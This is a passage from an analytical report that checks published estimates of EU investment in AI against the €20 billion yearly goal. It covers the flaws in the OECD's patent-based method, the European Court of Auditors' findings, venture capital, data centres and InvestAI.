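Some of the national results are impossible. Lithuania's ratio of AI patents to ICT patents is 1.33, so the OECD estimates that the country spent €1.7 billion on AI software out of €1.3 billion on software in total. This can happen because the OECD identifies AI patents partly by keywords and ICT patents by technology class, so an AI patent need not be an ICT patent. The method treats the ratio as a share, although it can exceed 1.

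The ratios for several small countries are simple fractions: one half in Croatia and Hungary, one third in Bulgaria and Malta, and one quarter in Latvia. Each is probably based on only a handful of patents, so one more application could change a country's estimate considerably.

The OECD puts Romania's spending on AI software and computers at zero because the data show no Romanian AI patents. Yet it also estimates that 57% of Romania's ICT specialists work on AI and together earn €3.6 billion a year, and these specialists presumably use computers. Slovenia has neither AI patents nor AI specialists in the data, and its estimated total AI investment is €69 million, about a fifth of Luxembourg's.

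The paper explains some of the national results by features of the country's economy. For example, it attributes Poland's €10.1 billion of pay for AI specialists, which is more than Italy's, to Poland's role as a centre for IT outsourcing. Outsourcing may well have increased the number of ICT specialists, but the share of them counted as AI specialists is based on university places, not on what Polish programmers work on.

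Ireland's figures are a problem in both studies. The OECD estimates that Ireland spends more on AI research than France (€4.3 billion against €3.9 billion), and the JRC's estimate for Ireland tripled in 2019. Evas and colleagues had already warned that multinationals inflate Ireland's investment statistics by shifting assets and sales proceeds to their subsidiaries there.

The estimates for earlier years are even harder to believe. According to Fonteneau and colleagues, AI research spending grew by €3.7 billion, or 12.7%, between 2019 and 2023, so it must have been close to €30 billion in 2019. By these estimates, the EU had already met the goal on research alone when the Commission restated it in the White Paper, and spending on AI data and equipment had reached about €20 billion by 2015, three years before the Commission first set the goal. The Commission, however, had put public and private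 AI research spending at €4–5 billion in 2017, and the JRC's upper estimate for 2020 was €4.8 billion.

The OECD's series for data and equipment also falls in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. The OECD attributes this largely to a decline in AI's share of patents. The series therefore does not track AI investment very well, since paperwork at patent offices can lower it even at the start of an AI boom.

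### The authors' defence

Fonteneau and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates "may appear higher than those typically reported", which they attribute to a broad definition of AI and a new way of identifying AI patents. They present the results as "broad estimates" that illustrate the strengths and limits of the approach. The OECD calls the method "experimental" on its data page, *Measuring AI investment*.

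They also acknowledge that the main weakness of their method is its assumption that if 5% of a country's patents concern AI, so does 5% of the matching investment. They write that this "may not be completely accurate" and has large implications for the results. Including some of the omitted items would raise the total. The estimate leaves out energy for AI and may miss ICT services that companies buy from abroad.

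The JRC used an equally broad definition, which also counted brands and staff training, so breadth cannot explain the jump from the JRC's figures.

The estimate was checked in two ways. In the first, most of the patent ratios were averaged with other indicators, and the total fell by only 6%, to €242 billion. France's estimate fell by €7 billion and Romania's rose by €3 billion. The small change in the total offers limited reassurance, because the indicator added for software and equipment, the share of AI specialists, is itself about 15 times the JRC's. In the second check, the coefficients were raised and lowered according to how much they vary between countries, which produced a range of €220–294 billion. If the coefficients are too high everywhere, this range is too high as well. Neither check used a coefficient anywhere near 1.31%.

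### The gap with the United States

Both studies compare the EU with the United States, but only for some of the items. The comparisons overlap on R&D and on data and equipment.

| | EU | United States | US relative to EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| JRC, 2020: R&D | €4.8 billion | €9.0 billion | 1.9 times |
| JRC, 2020: data and equipment | €4.6 billion | €9.5 billion | 2.1 times |
| OECD, 2023: R&D | €33.4 billion | €89.8 billion | 2.7 times |
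| OECD, 2023: data and equipment | €95.4 billion | €224.1 billion | 2.3 times |

On these items together, the United States invested about twice as much as the EU in 2020 and 2.4 times as much in 2023. The ratios are more believable than the totals, since coefficients that are too high inflate the figures for both economies, but they still call for some caution. The JRC applied the same 1.31% to equipment and software everywhere, so that part of its comparison reflects only general spending on computers and software, which is about twice as high in the United States. The OECD used national patent ratios, which reflect differences in AI but also in what each country's patent office accepts.

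The change between 2020 and 2023 may come from the new coefficients, so it is weak evidence that the gap has widened. Still, neither study found that Europe was catching up, which was the purpose of the goal.

### Official statistics are due around 2030

No estimate for a later year seems to have been published. The OECD plans to add 2024 and 2025 once the underlying data are complete. *From Frameworks to Factories* (Warso and Keseru, June 2026), a review of AI funding data written for the think tank Open Future, still lists the 2022 edition as the JRC's most recent. Warso and Keseru also found investment figures generally hard to verify and compare.

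Better numbers should come from the national accounts. In March 2025 the UN Statistical Commission adopted new international rules for these accounts, which list AI as a separate item within software for the first time. Fonteneau and colleagues expect the first national estimates by 2029–2030 at the latest. The UN Statistics Division gives the same years as the target for countries to adopt the rules, but the ISWGNA, the group of international organisations that manages them, says the dates are only guidelines. The EU also has to change its law. According to Verrinder's slides on the revision, a Commission proposal is planned for the end of 2026 and the main changes for 2030, the last year of the decade that the goal covers.

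The new statistics will be much narrower than the JRC and OECD estimates, covering AI systems that companies buy or build as lasting assets. Training data will go under a separate heading, and a monthly fee for a chatbot will probably count as a running cost, not investment. The AI figure will exclude brands and staff training. Statisticians will value AI that companies build for themselves at what it cost to make, which is expected to produce conservative figures, according to the OECD paper. The first official number could therefore be far below €257 billion even if AI investment has grown every year since 2023.

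## Checking the estimates against money that can be traced

Public records and deal databases show less than €20 billion a year going into AI in the EU. EU companies raised about €14 billion of venture capital for AI in 2025, and the EU's own AI grants came to about €0.7 billion a year in 2021 and 2022. Neither figure covers what companies spend on AI from their own funds, so the EU may still have met the goal, but nobody can trace most of the OECD's €257 billion to a recipient. The €200 billion the Commission announced for AI in 2025 is still mostly a pledge.

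### The EU budget

The Commission had set smaller targets for the money it controls: €1.5 billion for AI research and innovation in 2018–2020, then €1 billion a year in 2021–2027. The most thorough check is the European Court of Auditors' *EU:s ambitioner i fråga om artificiell intelligens* (2024), the Swedish edition of its Special Report 08/2024. The auditors searched project titles for terms such as "machine learning" and added up the EU's share of the grants.

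They found €1.4 billion for 2018–2020, just under the target. Of this, €0.2 billion went to countries outside the EU. For 2021–2022 they again found €1.4 billion, €600 million short of the target. The main reason was that EU lawmakers adopted Horizon Europe, the research programme for 2021–2027, only in April 2021, and the Commission signed very few AI grants that year.

The European Commission replied that it had mobilised more than €3 billion in 2021–2022 and so beaten the target. Its total differed from the auditors' because it counted money in calls for proposals, before grants are signed, and included AI work across the whole research programme. The auditors counted signed grants with AI in the title, which left out projects that use AI without naming it there.

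Even €1 billion a year is only 5% of the €20 billion goal. The largest national programmes, in France and Germany, add roughly another €1 billion a year. France announced €1.5 billion for 2018–2022 and the same again for 2022–2025, and Germany announced €5 billion for 2019–2025. Most of the money therefore had to come from companies and investors, and the auditors found little evidence that EU funding had attracted them. The EU paid 74% of the cost of AI projects in Horizon 2020, its previous research programme, compared with 78% for the programme as a whole. The new AI partnership with industry, one of the White Paper's six actions, had a target of €1.3 billion in private money, about a third of the combined target for the two partnerships it replaced.

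Other actions from the White Paper had also made slow progress:

- **The €100 million investment pilot** had paid out €394 million by the end of 2022, including private money. In a sample of 20 companies that received some of it, 60% showed no groundbreaking AI innovation and about half were outside the EU.
- **The testing sites** had a planned budget of €1.5 billion. The Commission had committed €110.8 million, to four sites.
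- **The "Adopt AI" programme** for public bodies, due in 2021, had not started. The Commission had begun a study instead.

The Commission answered that such a system takes time to build, and that the hubs and testing sites were fully operational by March 2024.

### The audit of the €20 billion goal

The auditors found no documented assessment behind the €20 billion, and no explanation of how the Commission would measure it. The Commission had also not told member states how much each should contribute. Only nine of the 20 national authorities that answered the auditors' survey had multi-year targets for public AI spending. The Commission had promised yearly reviews but produced a single internal report, in 2022, without checking how much it had invested itself.

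The Commission also left the goal unchanged in 2021, although the EU's investment gap with the United States had more than doubled between 2018 and 2020, to over €10 billion, according to the European Court of Auditors. The gap would have nearly doubled even if both had grown at the same rate, because the Joint Research Centre's estimate of EU investment nearly doubled over the same period. By the same estimates, the EU invested about €31–37 billion in 2018–2020, well above its first target of €20 billion in total for those years. The auditors concluded that the targets were too modest for a plan meant to make Europe globally competitive.

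National governments responded in the Council of the European Union's *Council Conclusions on the European Court of Auditors' Special Report No 08/2024* (2024).

| Auditors' criticism | Commission | Council |
|---|---|---|
| The investment targets are vague and outdated | agrees that the 2018 target "can no longer serve as a benchmark" | agrees, and asks for new targets |
| Member states have no targets of their own | rejects national targets, which could fragment and duplicate effort | also warns against them |
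| Nobody regularly monitors the plan | accepts, and plans monitoring with the OECD | welcomes the new monitoring |
| The EU does not label AI spending across its budget | rejects labelling as too burdensome | prefers to put the effort into using research results |
| AI funding has no performance indicators | considers the existing indicators sufficient | agrees that indicators are needed, and asks for a review |
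| Start-ups get little EU capital | refuses to study a dedicated scheme | doubts that one would help |

The Council is made up of the governments that would have had to meet national targets, so its opposition is unsurprising. But without those targets, no government can be held to the €20 billion goal.

The Commission's position on labelling is also awkward, because it relied on AI labels in Horizon Europe to report its €3 billion, then argued that labelling the rest of the budget would cost too much. It fairly points out that other programmes would need new legal provisions to collect the data. Without labels, though, auditors will probably have to search project titles again for the next audit.

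### Venture capital

Venture capital is money that investors put into young private companies in return for shares. It is easier to trace than most private spending because companies often announce their funding rounds.

| | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–2022, yearly average | about €13 billion | – | – |
| 2023 | €8 billion | €55 billion | €18 billion |
| 2025 | €14 billion | €172 billion | €12 billion |

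*The first row is a calculation from the auditors' statement that the pilot's €394 million equalled 1% of AI venture capital in the EU. Because they rounded that percentage, the true average could be anywhere from €9 billion to €26 billion. The 2025 figures are converted at $1.13 to the euro.*

The 2023 figures are OECD data reported in Science Business' *EU missed artificial intelligence targets due to Horizon Europe delay, auditors find* (2024), and the 2025 figures come from the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*. The data provider often adds deals later, so small differences between years mean little. The American lead is too large for these additions to matter, since US companies raised about seven times as much as EU companies in 2023 and twelve times as much in 2025.

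The EU figures exclude the United Kingdom, whose companies raised $13.8 billion in 2025, almost as much as the $15.8 billion raised in the EU. Together they raised about €26 billion, so venture capital alone would have exceeded €20 billion that year if the UK had still been a member.

A few deals account for much of the money. Worldwide, rounds of more than $100 million made up 73% of the total in 2025, while the median deal was $5 million. The five largest deals came to almost $63 billion, four times what all EU companies raised. In the EU, the French model developer Mistral raised €1.7 billion in one round, about 12% of the year's total. Warso and Keseru report that €1.3 billion of that round came from ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines. If ASML had spent the money on AI inside its own business, the venture capital figures would not have included it.

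The definition of an AI company also varies. Warso and Keseru searched two commercial databases for European AI companies founded since 2020 and found 8,036 in Crunchbase and 13,361 in Dealroom.

### Why venture capital cannot settle the question

Venture capital figures leave out most of what a large economy spends on AI. They don't include a carmaker hiring machine-learning engineers, a bank buying AI software or a cloud company building a data centre out of its profits, and they leave out most government spending. But they count the whole of an AI company's funding round, even if the company spends the money on advertising or on computers in another country.

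The OECD illustrates this point by comparing the top of its range for AI investment in the EU in 2023, €294 billion, with AI venture capital that year. It finds the estimate about 2.4 times as large, but the venture capital figure is worldwide and in dollars. The estimate is about 37 times the EU's own €8 billion of AI venture capital. Internal spending may well be several times venture capital, but a factor of 37 is another reason to distrust the estimate.

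The EU could have met the goal even if venture capital alone came to less than €20 billion. If companies' own spending on AI equalled half of what start-ups raised in 2025, the two together would pass €20 billion.

### Data centres

Data centres could make the largest difference to the total, but the available figures are mostly announcements, which do not show how much investors have spent. Microsoft, for example, announced €3.2 billion for Germany in February 2024 and €4 billion for France three months later, together almost as much as EU companies raised in AI venture capital in 2023. In February 2025, France announced €109 billion for AI, largely for data centres, which Science Business' *State of AI 2025* describes as entirely private investment. Spent evenly over five years, that amount would meet the goal of €20 billion a year on its own.

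Spending on public computing is easier to trace. EuroHPC, the partnership that buys Europe's public supercomputers, has chosen 19 sites as "AI factories", which give researchers and companies access to AI computing. In 2025 the Commission expected investment in supercomputers and AI factories to total up to €10 billion over 2021–2027, or about €1.4 billion a year, including money from member states and private partners.

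### Why the United States is so far ahead

The Commission partly blames finance, and told the auditors that the EU capital market is "less mature and more risk averse" than other leading markets. EU investors put $14.5 billion into AI companies around the world in 2025, less than the $20.7 billion from investors in the much smaller UK, although London firms also invest money for clients abroad. Large funding rounds are a particular problem. The EU's investment pilot did not cover companies that needed more than €100 million, and rounds of that size dominate AI funding.

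But companies can also raise money abroad. US companies raised $194 billion in 2025, while US investors supplied $124 billion to companies worldwide. Even if all the money from unidentified investors was American, at least $34 billion of what US companies raised came from abroad, more than twice what EU companies raised in total. Those foreign investors could have backed European companies but mostly chose American ones, so a shortage of European capital only partly explains why EU companies raised less.

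Scale may explain their choice. The United States has a single large market and technology giants that fund start-ups and research. In 2022 it also had 1,243 private companies worth more than $1 billion, compared with 222 in the EU, although this difference is as much a result of the investment gap as a cause. EU research is more scattered. The auditors found that the EU had funded three separate projects to classify types of AI, with no coordination between them. Yet Israel, with only about 10 million people, tied with the United States in 2024 for the most venture capital relative to the size of the economy. Israeli companies can sell to American customers and raise money from American investors, but European companies can do the same.

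Regulation is the most disputed explanation, and it probably isn't the main cause. AI venture capital in the EU has trailed the United States and China since 2015, before the GDPR applied and long before the AI Act. The UK kept most of the EU's data protection rules after it left, yet its companies raise almost as much as the EU's, even though its population is less than a sixth the size. Regulation may put off some investors, particularly when they don't know which duties will apply or when. The auditors wrote that stricter data protection and less developed cloud services make it harder for EU companies to collect, store and share data. They also noted that the Commission's impact assessment for the AI Act gave no evidence of how far the rules would attract investors.

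Energy matters more for data centres than for start-ups. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness put electricity prices for EU companies at two to three times the American level. A rough calculation suggests this is a modest handicap. A site with 100,000 AI chips, at 1.5 kilowatts each including cooling, uses about 1.3 terawatt-hours a year. At €100 per megawatt-hour, its electricity bill is about €130 million a year. Halving the price would save about €330 million over five years, or about 8% of a €4 billion construction cost. A long wait for a grid connection could be a bigger handicap, but American developers face that problem too.

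Finance and scale therefore explain the gap in venture capital better than regulation or energy. They also reinforce each other, since investors invest large sums where they have already seen companies grow large.

### InvestAI and the gigafactories

In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen announced InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI. The EU AI Champions Initiative, a group of companies and investors led by the venture capital firm General Catalyst, pledged €150 billion of this, and the EU would add €50 billion. The plan included a €20 billion fund for up to five "gigafactories", computing sites for training the largest models, with around 100,000 or more advanced AI chips each.

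Warso and Keseru call InvestAI's €200 billion a tenfold increase on the 2018 ambition, but they are comparing a total with a yearly amount. The White Paper's goal of €20 billion a year also adds up to €200 billion over a decade. InvestAI is more ambitious only if the money arrives faster or comes on top of existing investment.

When they tried to trace the money, they found much less than the headline figure:

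| Amount | What it is | Status in the first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| €200 billion | InvestAI in total | political target |
| €150 billion | private share | pledge, with no published details of who will invest in what |
| €20 billion | gigafactory fund | structure unfinished, no private capital raised by April |
| €4.12 billion | EU contribution to EuroHPC | in law, but also pays for supercomputers and AI factories |

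Most of the €4.12 billion is not new. The EU had already provided up to €3.08 billion for EuroHPC in 2021, so the increase is about €1 billion, or 0.5% of the €200 billion. According to Warso and Keseru, the Commission also presented €1 billion a year for AI as a new milestone in its Apply AI Strategy, although the amount and the programmes funding it were the same as in the 2018 plan.

Through EuroHPC, the EU may pay up to 17% of the cost of building and equipping each gigafactory. The rest would have to come from member states, private partners and the €20 billion fund.

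As a condition of the private pledge, its signatories also asked the EU for a two-year pause in the AI Act's duties for high-risk AI and general-purpose models. In July 2026, the EU delayed the high-risk duties but not those for general-purpose models.

It will be hard to tell whether the signatories invest what they pledged. They decide which investments count towards the €150 billion, and no official record separates these from deals that would have happened anyway. At the 2025 rate, EU companies would raise about €70 billion in AI venture capital over five years even without InvestAI, almost half the amount pledged.
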